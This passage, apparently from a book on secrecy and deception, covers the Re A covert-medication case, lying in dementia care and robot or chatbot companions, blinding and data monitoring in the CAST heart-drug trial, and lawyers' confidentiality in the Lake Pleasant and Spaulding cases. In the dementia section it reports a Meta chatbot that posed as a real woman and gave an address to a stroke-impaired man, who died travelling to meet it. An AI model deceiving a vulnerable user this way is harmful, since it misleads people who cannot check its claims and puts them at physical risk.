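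The plan explained the reasons as well as the facts, which has made debriefing more effective in experiments. It also began with the news A most wanted to hear, and timed the admission of the secret medication close to her return home.

She went home on July 5, 2024. At a hearing that October, her mother said that A was taking the hormones every day by choice. Martin, who watched that hearing too, reports that the mother's lawyer said others had tried and failed for five years to get A to take them, and her mother had persuaded her "within a day". The judge was cautious about that account but called the return home a success.

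It is not clear whether A was taking the tablets. A blood test in hospital in September did not show the expected hormone levels. A hospital doctor said this was not evidence that she had stopped, because she had been unwell, and she did take them in hospital. Dr X had earlier testified that such tests show only whether someone has taken the medicine in the previous 24 hours, so one result is weak evidence either way. A refused to see the hormone consultant, and her family doctor was to take over, but she had been refusing to see hormone specialists before she learned of the secret treatment.

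The judge ended the main proceedings and ordered a review within a year, which he said might take place on paper, without a hearing. There may therefore be no further public record of how A is doing.

### What went wrong in the closed court

Poole himself identified the most serious flaw, which is that nobody in the closed hearings opposed the plan. Judge Moir had asked how she would hear opposing views, and the lawyers told her that the Official Solicitor would supply a list of pros and cons. She got the list, but the Official Solicitor supported the application, as did the hospital and the council. Someone trying to defeat the plan would have had to do more than list arguments against it. They might have asked the judge to authorise the treatment only until A reached puberty, or to require a plan for telling her before the first dose.

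This also ruled out an appeal. The three parties who knew about the decision agreed with it, and the mother, who would probably have challenged it, did not know about it. No higher court reviewed any of the secret treatment until 2024.

In national security cases, British judges can partly make up for excluding someone by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for that person but may not discuss it with them. A special advocate could have argued the mother's side in 2020 and, if the rules allowed it, appealed.

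The lack of a plan for ending the secrecy did more damage in the end. The 2020 judgment considered what to do if A discovered the secret. The hospital's lawyer suggested that social care staff could manage her loss of trust and that she could prepare her own meals. But the judgment did not say when the secrecy should stop or who would tell her, although the doctors wanted her to take hormones for life. In 2024 Poole wrote that anyone who starts giving a patient hidden medication should first ask how and when it will end.

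About 18 months after the judge asked for an exit plan, he still didn't have one. The people he had asked to write it thought the secret should continue, and they had a good reason to put off telling A, because she would be angry with them. Probably somebody else should write the plan, or the permission for secret medication should lapse on a fixed date unless a judge renews it.

To hide the tablets from A, the authorities also had to keep her where staff could prepare her food, restrict her contact with her mother, deceive the mother and her lawyers, and later forbid the mother to speak freely to her daughter. Poole thought that, had it not been for the hidden treatment, nobody could reasonably have justified keeping A away from home by 2024.

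The deception also misled members of the public. Martin watched the open hearing in April 2022 and could not understand why A had apparently spent two years in a care home without receiving the treatment she was there for. She and a colleague published an article on that basis and later had to correct it. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Reflections on open justice and transparency in the light of Re A* (2022) reproduces a complaint to the judge that the court had put the group in an "invidious position". Observers attend so that the public can trust what courts do in its name, but the court had allowed them to misinform the public.

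### Whether the treatment was worth it

A has gone through puberty, and that can't be reversed. She is also less likely to suffer the worst effects of her condition. But she spent five years in a home she hated, and for more than two of those years she could not see her mother. In early 2024 she sobbed to her solicitor that she was "in hell".

The successful outcome at home doesn't show that the deception had never been necessary. In 2018 and 2019 A had refused the tablets at home, and the judge found that her mother was part of the reason. By 2024 the mother had seen that the treatment worked and said that she supported it. A also knew that she had been taking the hormones for years and that they had helped. Martin suggests that the mother may at first have failed to encourage treatment, and that A may later have refused it because of what the authorities had done to her. If so, A could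 not have been treated openly in 2018, and the separation helped to prolong her refusal.

After A moved to the maintenance dose in June 2022, it was much more doubtful that the secrecy was necessary. The original aim was to bring on puberty before more damage occurred. Maintenance also mattered, because Dr X said that if she stopped, she would lose about 20% of her bone density and her risk of heart and blood vessel disease would rise by at least 88%, though he could not say how large that risk was to begin with. But these dangers were mostly decades away, and the secrecy lasted another two years even though there was time to tell her the truth and try again.

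On this evidence, the 2020 decision would look defensible if the court had set a limit on it. Most of the later harm came from treating permission to start the secret medication as permission to continue it.

### The 2023 guidance

The case led the Court of Protection to issue guidance on closed hearings in February 2023. The main points are these:

- A closed hearing must be a last resort, and whoever asks for one must show that they have explored less restrictive alternatives.
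- A senior judge should normally hear it.
- The court must record its reasons, so that it can disclose them later and so that the excluded person can appeal quickly.
- The court and the parties who know must keep reviewing whether they can tell the excluded person.
- The court must decide what to say to the excluded person, and to any public observers, at later open hearings.

The guidance also says that staying silent about a closed hearing may sometimes be acceptable, but that "active deception" should be a last resort because it could destroy confidence in the courts. It adds that running open and closed proceedings side by side, as happened to A's mother, is difficult or impossible to reconcile with people's rights.

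These rules would have helped the mother and the observers more than A. They govern what a court may hide from the people in a case, not when a care home may give someone medicine secretly. They don't require an opposing advocate either. Davidson (2023), in *Cloak & dagger in the Court of Protection?*, criticised the lack of legal safeguards around covert medication. The Court of Appeal had a chance to address that in 2024, when the lawyers offered it draft guidance, but it decided the case was unsuitable for general rules.

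### Approving an outright lie

In an earlier case the Court of Protection had approved deception more openly. A woman known as AB learned in 2000 that she had HIV and willingly took treatment until 2008, when she became severely mentally ill. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deceiving in the name of best interests* describes her delusions that she was acting in a film about HIV, was married to a famous sportsman and did not have the virus. Without the HIV drugs she would soon have been at risk of death.

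Suesspicious Minds' *Would I lie to you baby, would I lie to you?* (2018), a lawyer's blog post on the judgment, quotes Mr Justice Mostyn's distinction between passive deception, which hides the truth, and active deception, which suggests something false. He doubted there was much moral difference between them. In 2016 he approved the plan for AB, which involved active deception.

His main reason was that AB had chosen this treatment when she was able to decide. He gave "virtually no weight" to her present objections and considerable weight to her past wishes. The deception was therefore close to carrying out her own instructions. As far as the court knew, A had never had capacity to make the decision, and she had never wanted the hormones, so Judge Moir had only other people's view of what was good for her.

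Mostyn also said that if AB learned the truth and actively resisted, the case would return to court, which would have to consider whether to force the drugs on her every day. This plan did not provide for telling her if she recovered, though her psychiatrist thought recovery unlikely.

*Deceiving patients*, a note by the hospital lawyer Wheeler, distinguishes deceptions by whether the patient is likely to discover them. A patient may never find out about a sedative in a strongly flavored drink, but she will notice an unexpected scar, and may then resent the trick more than the treatment. Wheeler advises doctors to go to court before using deception of the second kind. Puberty is more like the scar than the sedative, so A's doctors needed a plan from the start for what to do if she found out.

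### Machines that play along with dementia

Carers of people with dementia face a version of this problem many times a day. A widow might ask when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home from work. If the carer tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, then forget and ask again. Many carers would tell her he's running late. In a 2006 survey of 112 care staff led by the British psychologist Ian James, nearly all said lies were used in their work.

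Defenders of this practice say that the truth does her no good if she can't remember it, and that hearing it hurts her each time. The small group of people with dementia whom Anna Day and colleagues interviewed for a 2011 study generally accepted lies told in the person's best interests. Critics answer that carers also lie to save time, that people with dementia often have clear moments, and that someone who catches a carer lying may stop trusting the person who feeds and washes them.

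The argument also extends to robots such as PARO, a furry robotic seal from Japan that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people benefit from robot pets mainly by mistaking them for real animals, and that encouraging this mistake is wrong even if it makes them happy. One reply is that people enjoy dolls and films without being fooled. With a person who has dementia, though, it may be unclear whether they are enjoying the robot as a toy or believe it is a real animal.

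In the largest well-known trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some had short sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. People talked to and looked at the working seal more than the inactive one. Video recordings showed less agitation with PARO than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. The trial did not separate people who took the seal for an animal from people who knew it was a toy, so it can't show whether the false belief did any good.

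Talking machines bear more directly on the widow's question. The nearest older method is simulated presence therapy, in which staff play a recording of a relative's voice to someone with dementia. A 2017 Cochrane review found only three trials, with 144 participants in total, and rated the evidence too poor to support a conclusion. A chatbot could go much further by answering the widow as her husband, in his voice, for as long as she wanted to talk.

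It could also make things up, and a person may act on what it says. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot posing as a young woman had assured him that she was real and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died of his injuries. Meta had not designed the chatbot for people with dementia, but they can use the same apps as everyone else.

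A carer who tells the widow that her husband is running late can see whether she relaxes or goes to wait by the front door. A chatbot that says he'll be back at six gives her a reason to go and wait, and it may not notice if she does. It is safer for the chatbot to ask about him. "You're thinking about him. How did you two meet?" creates no new false belief, though it leaves the old one in place. Busy carers may not have time for that conversation at three in the morning, but a chatbot does, so the argument that a lie is needed to get her through the night is weaker for a chatbot.

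If a family still wants a machine to go along with the false beliefs of a woman with dementia, the rules on hidden medicine give them a reasonable procedure. Early in her illness, they can ask what she would want, as Mostyn looked to AB's earlier choices. Later, the family and care staff can agree in writing which beliefs the machine may go along with, and what it should do if she asks directly whether her husband is dead. They should also read its conversations with her regularly. A eventually found out what the staff had done and could object in court, but a woman with advancing dementia will probably never find out, so somebody else has to check on her behalf.

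## The CAST heart-drug trial and who may know what in a blinded study

The staff who hid hormones in a young woman's food in the *Re A* case had no plan for telling her. Drug trials also keep patients from knowing what is in their pills, sometimes for years, but they agree to this beforehand, and the secrecy has a planned end. A few people who don't run the trial can also see the results as they build up, and patients' lives can depend on what they notice. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 as a test of drugs that many heart doctors expected to save lives. Less than two years later, its monitoring board stopped two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying more often than patients taking a placebo.

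### Why patients agree not to know

Blinding means keeping people in a trial, often both the patients and their doctors, from knowing who gets which treatment. A patient who knows she has the real drug may expect to feel better and say that she does, which is a problem in the trials of open-label placebos. A doctor who knows who has the drug may read a treated patient's borderline scan more generously, or prescribe something extra for a patient on the placebo. Blinding spreads these hopes and biases evenly between the groups, though it doesn't remove them.

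Patients in a properly run blinded trial don't know which treatment they are getting, but nobody has lied to them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes the standard rules that drug regulators and companies use for trials. Under its current guideline, E6(R3), before patients consent, researchers should tell them the probability of getting each treatment and that they may leave at any time. These patients agree only not to know which treatment they get, whereas volunteers in authorised deception agree to be misled.

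Consent can still go wrong because some patients assume their doctor has picked the treatment that suits them best, a mistake ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. A researcher who notices this and says nothing, because the patient might otherwise leave the trial, has started to deceive her.

### What CAST tested

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman cite research linking an increase in these beats to a fourfold higher death rate. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very effectively. Doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide during the 1980s because many believed that a drug that calmed the heart's rhythm must also prevent deaths, though earlier trials had not shown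 this.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, sponsored CAST to find out. It planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. The trial worked like this:

1. Each patient openly tried one or more of the three drugs.
2. If a drug suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats, the patient could continue. Those who got worse or could not tolerate the drugs left.
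3. A random process gave each remaining patient either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.
4. The researchers counted sudden deaths from heart rhythm problems, and deaths from any cause.

So every patient on the placebo had recently done well on a real drug, at least according to the heart recordings. A doctor who believed in the drugs would have thought these patients unlucky, but the blinding kept him from knowing who they were, so he couldn't treat them differently to compensate.

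### What the board could see

An independent group, the Data and Safety Monitoring Board, was to review the results twice a year. It first met in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled. The investigators had designed their statistical analysis to test only for a benefit. The board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a threshold for harm, which it called "advisory" because it did not want the threshold to be binding.

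In January 1988 the board decided to stay partly blind itself, to remain objective. It would see the results under code names but could ask for the real names whenever it needed them.

That September the board looked at early data on 1,147 patients. Three of the 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, and so had 19 of the 571 on "Drug Y". If the treatments were equally safe, chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a thousand. But 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, and the board wanted data on long-term use. It made no recommendation, did not ask which group was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

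"Drug Y" was the label for the active drugs. The trial's coordinating center, which checked the data every month, told the NHLBI in late January 1989 that the gap had widened. NHLBI officials saw unblinded figures on February 13, and the board learned which group was which on March 2. The board asked the center to make sure nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to search the clinics for deaths they had not yet reported.

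The results still held when the board met in April. Of the patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, 33 had died suddenly, compared with 9 of those assigned to the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 and 22. The board recommended stopping both drugs when only about 15% of the expected deaths had occurred. It told the NHLBI the same day and the investigators the next. The news went quickly to regulators in the three countries involved and to the public, because many patients outside the trial were taking the same drugs.

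The final count, which includes a few people whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped, was as follows:

| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

At one year, 95% of the placebo patients and 90% of those on the drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

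The board let the trial of moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and the early results slightly favored it. Deaths during the opening weeks had seemed high, but every patient had been on a real drug then, so there was no comparison group. The board therefore changed the design so that some patients started on a placebo. In the first two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on the placebo, and the board ended that trial too, in July 1991.

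### Whether the board waited too long

DeMets and Friedman think stopping in September 1988 would have been a mistake. Clinics were slow to report deaths, and a complete count for that month would have been 22 against 10, not 19 against 3. By my calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 22 against 10 about one time in 20. If the board had stopped the trial and the evidence had then weakened, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs, and more patients would have died outside the trial than in it.

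That is a good argument against stopping in September, but not for keeping the board blinded or waiting six months. If the board had known that Drug Y stood for the real drugs, it could have ordered the search of the clinics immediately and met again within weeks. By April, at least 11 more patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, though some would probably have died anyway.

The codes also kept the board from knowing whether it was looking at evidence of harm or of benefit. If Drug Y had been the placebo, the same numbers would have meant that the drugs were saving lives, and the board would have been right to wait for firmer proof. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says that it usually takes less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, but a board can't apply that rule if it sees only letters.

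The FDA treats trial results as unblinded once someone sorts them by group, even if the groups are labeled only A and B. It expects the data monitoring committee to know which treatment each group received, and no one else to see the treatment names or the comparison between groups.

### Who holds the list

Before a blinded trial starts, a computer usually generates a randomization list that matches each patient number to a treatment. A statistician or pharmacy separate from the treating doctors keeps the list, and the bottles carry only code numbers. Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) should write down who will learn the treatment assignments, when and why, and who must not.

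If a patient in a trial arrives at a hospital unconscious, the trial doctor may need to know what she has taken. Under the guideline, the doctor must be able to find this out quickly, from the first day of the trial, without revealing any other patient's treatment. The doctor must then record what was done and explain it to the sponsor.

Blinded trials have different procedures for revealing which treatment a patient received. In a fertility trial described in *Duration of luteal support (DOLS) with progesterone pessaries*, the on-call pharmacist could break the code through a 24-hour telephone line. A trial of a painkiller for injured children, *Inhaled methoxyflurane (Penthrox®) versus placebo for injury-associated analgesia in children*, used a 24-hour electronic system. Under the protocol, doctors were to use it only if there was a safety problem and knowing the treatment would change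 the patient's care.

Emergency unblinding would not have exposed the danger in CAST. Heart attack survivors often die suddenly, so a doctor who looked up a dead patient's treatment would have learned very little. Finding the danger required comparing hundreds of patients in each group. An ethics committee can't do that either, because it generally sees only blinded results during a trial.

### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

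The more often researchers check a trial's results, the more likely they are to see an effect that isn't there. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers will announce an effect if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as theirs less than 5% of the time. If they look once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop at the first "significant" result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

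Researchers therefore set stopping boundaries, which require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. If they look five times, they can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by accepting, at each one, only results that chance would produce less than 1.6% of the time. Another method starts with a threshold of about one in 200,000 and relaxes it to about 4% at the final look. This suits most trials better, because early results rest on few patients and fluctuate more.

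CAST used a flexible version of the stopping boundary, developed by DeMets and the statistician Gordon Lan, that sets the threshold based on the share of expected deaths that have occurred. A board can therefore hold an extra meeting without invalidating the calculation. The boundary is only a guide, because the board also has to consider side effects, the quality of the data, and whether doctors will believe the result.

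### A committee that knows and may not tell

Boards like CAST's are now usually called data monitoring committees. The idea goes back to a 1967 report to the National Heart Institute, whose advisers thought that someone had to watch the data for the patients' sake, but that the people running a trial could not be expected to judge the data objectively.

Under the FDA guidance, members should have no stake in the product beyond their pay for serving, no other role in the trial and no strong public views on the treatment. They discuss the comparison in closed sessions with the statistician who prepared it. If they see no reason to change the trial, they can send the sponsor a single sentence recommending that it continue as designed.

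The sponsor still has a lot of power over the data monitoring committee. It usually appoints the members, and it decides whether to follow their advice. The guidance recommends telling the FDA about any advice that concerns safety, but it isn't binding and was still a draft in 2026, as Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without consent. ICH says a sponsor "may consider" having one.

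When patients consent, researchers promise to tell them promptly about anything that might affect their willingness to continue, and this arrangement makes that promise hard to keep to the letter. Any patient in CAST would have wanted to know that one group had 3 deaths and the other had 19. In effect, patients let the committee decide when a trend is solid enough to count as information. The committee is like Clarke's well-informed Aunt Mabel, except that it doesn't know the patients personally and can keep watching after they have joined. Researchers would be making a more honest promise if consent forms said that a committee may see early signs of harm or benefit and not pass them on at once.

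Some data monitoring committees withhold interim results even from regulators. In RECOVERY, a large British trial of treatments for COVID-19, doctors knew what each patient was getting, but the committee kept the combined results secret. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes several occasions when the UK drug regulator asked for recruitment to be suspended or for unblinded figures on deaths. The committee's principle was not to disclose these figures, partly because regulators who had seen partial results might close a treatment arm too soon, and partly because they would later have to judge the finished trial impartially.

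This independence means that nobody outside can correct a committee that misjudges the evidence. The best remedy is probably to review its decisions after the trial. The FDA recommends keeping the minutes and the data behind each interim analysis, and may ask for them then.

### Sponsors who learned the results

The NHLBI saw CAST's unblinded results more than two weeks before the board did. This seems to have done no harm, and the agency had no drug to sell, unlike Orexigen, the company behind the obesity drug Contrave.

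The FDA wanted to be sure that Contrave did not raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and allowed Orexigen to apply for approval once about a quarter of the expected events in the 9,000-patient LIGHT trial had occurred. The company therefore had a legitimate use for the early results, provided they stayed confidential. But NEJM (2015), a blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that Orexigen shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company. The FDA approved the drug in 2014 but said it no longer trusted the trial and Orexigen would have to run another.

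In March 2015 Orexigen published the results in a patent and a securities filing. There were 35 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug and 59 among those on the placebo. The company's shares rose 32%, according to Scrip's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*.

In the next quarter of the trial, the earlier result reversed, with 55 events on the drug and 43 on the placebo. At the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, a difference that chance could easily explain. Cleveland Clinic gave these figures when it announced that the academics leading the trial had halted it, in a statement in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015). Steven Nissen, who chaired their committee, told TCTMD that they had not wanted to stop the trial but the leak left them no choice (*Controversial LIGHT Trial Now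 Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*).

It is hard to know how often this happens. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting standard for trials that can change course partway through, cites two reviews in which the reports of 76% and 60% of such trials did not explain how interim results were kept from influencing the people running them. Some of those trials may have had good safeguards that went unreported.

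### When patients guess

Nobody has a good figure for how often blinding fails, because few researchers check. In 2007 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials had reported testing whether the blinding worked.

Patients can sometimes tell that they have taken a drug because its effects are strong. In a trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder, published in 2023, about 94% of patients who got MDMA and 75% of those who got the placebo correctly guessed which they had taken. Guessing at random would have given about 50%. This was one of the main worries of the FDA's advisers when they considered MDMA the following year, because part of the benefit might have come from patients' hopes.

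How much a failure of blinding matters depends on what the trial measures. Some of CAST's doctors might have suspected from a heart recording that a patient was on a real drug, but they were unlikely to be wrong about whether the patient was alive. In a trial that asks patients how distressed they feel, a similar suspicion could influence the answers.

### Telling patients at the end, or sooner

Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor should publish the results when a trial finishes and tell doctors what each of their patients took. The doctors should then pass this on to patients who want to know. These expectations are qualified by phrases such as "where relevant" and when the information "is available from the sponsor", so a patient may have to ask.

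The COVID-19 vaccine trials raised the question of whether patients can insist on knowing earlier. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first vaccines for emergency use, while tens of thousands of volunteers were still in trials without knowing whether they had been vaccinated. They had accepted that uncertainty when nobody knew whether the vaccines worked. Now a volunteer who learned she had received the placebo could get vaccinated.

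The companies had partly prepared for this. According to *The ethics of clinical research in the era of COVID-19*, Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen had provided for unblinding placebo recipients who wanted to leave the trial to get a vaccine they were eligible for. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure to Conduct Phase 3 COVID-19* reports that in the American trials, Moderna began unblinding its volunteers soon after authorisation and offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the FDA had not authorised, also unblinded its volunteers early so that they could get another company's.

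This was fair to the volunteers, but it left the researchers without the comparison group they needed to find out how long protection lasted. Unblinding could also change people's behavior. *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover in COVID-19 Vaccine Efficacy* warns that people who learned they were vaccinated might stop wearing masks, or ignore a mild cough that an unvaccinated volunteer would report.

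*Vaccine trials during a pandemic* discusses a compromise in which only people at high risk, such as older volunteers and health workers, would be unblinded. They had the strongest claim to know whether they had received the vaccine, since they could have been vaccinated outside the trial. A healthy 25-year-old who would have waited months for a vaccine anyway lost little by staying blinded until then.

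Novavax protected its placebo recipients without telling them which injections they had received. Volunteers who wanted another company's vaccine could ask to be unblinded. From April 2021, everyone still blinded got a second course of injections. People who had first received the placebo now got the vaccine, and the others got the placebo. Nobody learned the order, so researchers could still compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late. The people vaccinated first got extra injections that did nothing for them, and the placebo recipients who stayed blinded had gone unprotected for months after other vaccines became available.

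## The Lake Pleasant murder case and lawyers' duty to keep secrets without lying

Patients in a blinded trial agree that a committee may know things they don't, but the people from whom lawyers keep secrets usually haven't agreed to anything. American lawyers' rules let them stay silent about a great deal but almost never let them lie, even in a good cause. A defense lawyer who knows that his client killed a missing woman, and where her body is, may have to keep this from her parents, but he may not lie to them about it.

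### Two missing women

In the summer of 1973 Robert Garrow, a mechanic from Syracuse, New York, was charged with murdering an 18-year-old student who had been camping in the Adirondack mountains. His lawyers were Frank Armani, who had never handled a murder trial, and Armani's more experienced friend Francis Belge. Garrow told them he had also killed other people, including two missing women, Susan Petz and Alicia Hauck, and he told them where he had left the women's bodies.

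The lawyers went to check and found Petz's body in the airshaft of a mine. Belge later found Hauck's in a Syracuse cemetery. They photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the police and the families kept searching. Hauck's father begged for information and got none. The lawyers did suggest to the prosecutor that they might help find the women if Garrow could go to a mental hospital instead of prison, but the prosecutor refused. Other people found the bodies by chance about five months after Garrow's confession.

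The secret came out at Garrow's trial in Lake Pleasant in June 1974, when the defense used the other killings as evidence that he was insane. The jury convicted him anyway. The lawyers received death threats. A grand jury investigated both but indicted only Belge, under two public health laws, one requiring a decent burial and the other requiring people to report a death that no doctor attended.

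In *People v. Belge* (1975), Judge Ormand Gale of the Onondaga County Court dismissed the charges. He reasoned that a lawyer who doesn't know all the facts can give his client only "half of a defense", and that clients won't reveal those facts unless the lawyer keeps them secret. Garrow also had a constitutional right not to incriminate himself, which would be worthless if the state could get the same information from his lawyer. Gale weighed this against what he called "the trivia of a pseudo-criminal statute". He admitted that a charge of obstructing justice would have made his decision much harder.

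In *People v. Belge* (1975), the New York Appellate Division agreed that the privilege protected Belge, but expressed "serious concern" about treating it as absolute and wrote that lawyers must also observe basic standards of decency. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, let the dismissal stand in *People v. Belge* (1976) without deciding whether the privilege covered what Belge did. Gale had also dismissed the case "in the interests of justice", and the court had no power to review that kind of discretion. One judge dissented because Gale had never explained why justice required dismissal.

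The state bar's ethics committee approved of the lawyers' silence. Their best defense is that, without a promise of secrecy, Garrow would probably have told them nothing, and the families would have been no better off. This defense depends on how much clients know and care about confidentiality. Some would confide in their lawyers anyway, and a rule that let lawyers reveal where a body was, without saying how they knew, might not deter many confessions. In this case, though, a tip from Garrow's lawyers would have implicated him.

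Besides keeping the secret, Belge moved part of Hauck's remains to get it into a photograph, and the lawyers later destroyed the pictures and a diagram that Garrow had drawn. In *People v. Meredith* (1981), a case about a murder victim's wallet, California's Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what a defense team sees but not the original location of evidence the team removes, because removing it stops the police from finding it. Under that rule, Belge would have been in a stronger legal position if he had looked at the remains without moving them.

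### What the rules allow

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. Four of them mark the boundary between secrecy and deceit:

- Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information about representing a client unless the client agrees, the work implicitly requires it, or an exception applies.
- Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or offer evidence he knows is false. If his client has lied on the witness stand, he must take steps to correct it, which can include telling the judge, even though Rule 1.6 would otherwise keep the information secret.
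- Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone else while representing a client. He must also speak up if silence would help the client commit a crime or fraud, but only where Rule 1.6 allows it.
- Rule 8.4(c) forbids "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation" generally, and applies outside court and outside work for clients.

Lawyers owe an opponent much less candor than they owe a judge. They generally don't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side, and a comment on Rule 4.1 allows for bluffing in negotiations about an acceptable price. But the same comments treat misleading half-truths as misrepresentations, so lawyers may not use them.

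It is less clear whether silence alone can break Rule 8.4(c). According to *General Candor Rules*, a chapter on *RPC 8.4(b), (c)*, older ABA opinions suggested it could in some situations, but the ABA's ethics committee seems to have retreated from this view. In 1974, for example, the committee held that secretly recording a telephone call broke the rule's predecessor even where the recording was legal, and in 2001 it withdrew that opinion.

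These rules also explain why a careful lawyer declines to answer some questions, whatever the true answer is. If Hauck's father asks ten lawyers whether their clients have mentioned his daughter, and nine say no while the tenth declines to comment, he can infer that the tenth lawyer's client has mentioned her. Declining protects the secret only if lawyers also decline when they have nothing to hide.

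The most important exception to secrecy in the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* (2024) lets a lawyer reveal what he reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". An earlier version applied only when the client was about to commit a crime and the harm was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* illustrates the change with a company that has dumped plutonium. Because people may not die of it for years, a lawyer could not have warned anyone under the old wording but can under the new one. The Oregon State Bar quotes a similar example from the ABA's commentary, about a client who accidentally releases toxic waste into a town's water supply.

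The ABA's exception uses the word "may", so a lawyer who stays silent and lets someone die has not broken it. Some states require lawyers to reveal the information. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* notes that Illinois lawyers "shall" do so, and North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) has the same requirement.

The exception applies to a client who is still dangerous, so it would not have helped the Hauck and Petz families, because the women were already dead. Garrow escaped from prison in 1978, and officers searching his cell found a list of people he meant to kill, including both lawyers. Armani told the police where Garrow might hide, and they found him near the prison and shot him dead.

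Confidentiality is at its worst when an innocent person is in prison for a client's crime. In Illinois, Alton Logan served 26 years for a murder that another man, Andrew Wilson, had admitted to his own lawyers. They wrote down what they knew, sealed it in a box, and revealed it only after Wilson died, with the permission he had given them. Imprisonment isn't obviously "bodily harm", so most states' rules would probably still have required their silence. Massachusetts and Alaska have added exceptions for wrongful imprisonment. That seems right, since Logan was losing years of his life while the lawyers kept the secret, whereas nothing the Lake Pleasant lawyers could have said would have saved Hauck.

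### Silence that endangered a life

On August 24, 1956, two cars collided in Minnesota and badly injured David Spaulding, a 20-year-old passenger in the car that John Zimmerman was driving. Spaulding sued both sides. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) describes what Zimmerman's lawyers then learned and kept to themselves.

They had sent Spaulding to a neurologist, Hewitt Hannah, who reported in February 1957 that Spaulding had an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the main artery from the heart. Hannah warned that it might burst and kill him, but could not say whether the accident had caused it. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. His lawyer never asked for Hannah's report, though the rules of procedure would have allowed it. A week after the report, Spaulding settled for $6,500, believing that he was recovering.

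Two years later, the army reserve sent him for a checkup, and his family doctor found the aneurysm. A surgeon operated soon afterwards. Spaulding went back to court, and the judges set the settlement aside.

The justices set the settlement aside because Spaulding was legally a minor, so a judge had to approve it, and the defense let the judge do so without knowing about the worst injury. They did not rule that the lawyers had broken a duty to save his life, and accepted that perhaps "no canon of ethics or legal obligation" had required them to tell him. The trial court had called the defense's silence a calculated risk. It also said that if Spaulding had been an adult, it would probably have left him to seek whatever remedy he had against his own doctor and lawyer.

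No one lied to Spaulding, so the lawyers would not clearly have broken Rule 4.1 even if it had existed. But they deceived him by the definitions used here, because they knew he had a false belief about his own body and their client gained from leaving it uncorrected. In Lake Pleasant, by contrast, the families knew that they didn't know what had happened. The rules distinguish the two cases poorly because they depend mainly on whether the lawyer made a false statement, not on the purpose of his silence.

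Today Rule 1.6 would let Zimmerman's lawyers warn Spaulding if they thought his death "reasonably certain", but Hannah had written only that the aneurysm might burst, and a cautious lawyer could read that as meeting the threshold or not. The Illinois rule would turn the permission into a duty without making the threshold clearer. It would have been simpler to ask Zimmerman, since a client can always agree to disclosure, and many people would rather pay more than let a young man they had injured die. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anybody asked him.

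### A prosecutor poses as a defense lawyer

In July 1998 William Neal murdered three women with an axe-like maul near Denver and raped a fourth. He held her and two of her friends at gunpoint for 30 hours, then left, telling them to call the police and have officers page him. A sheriff's deputy, Cheryl Zimmerman, kept him talking on his cell phone for three and a half hours, but the police couldn't trace him.

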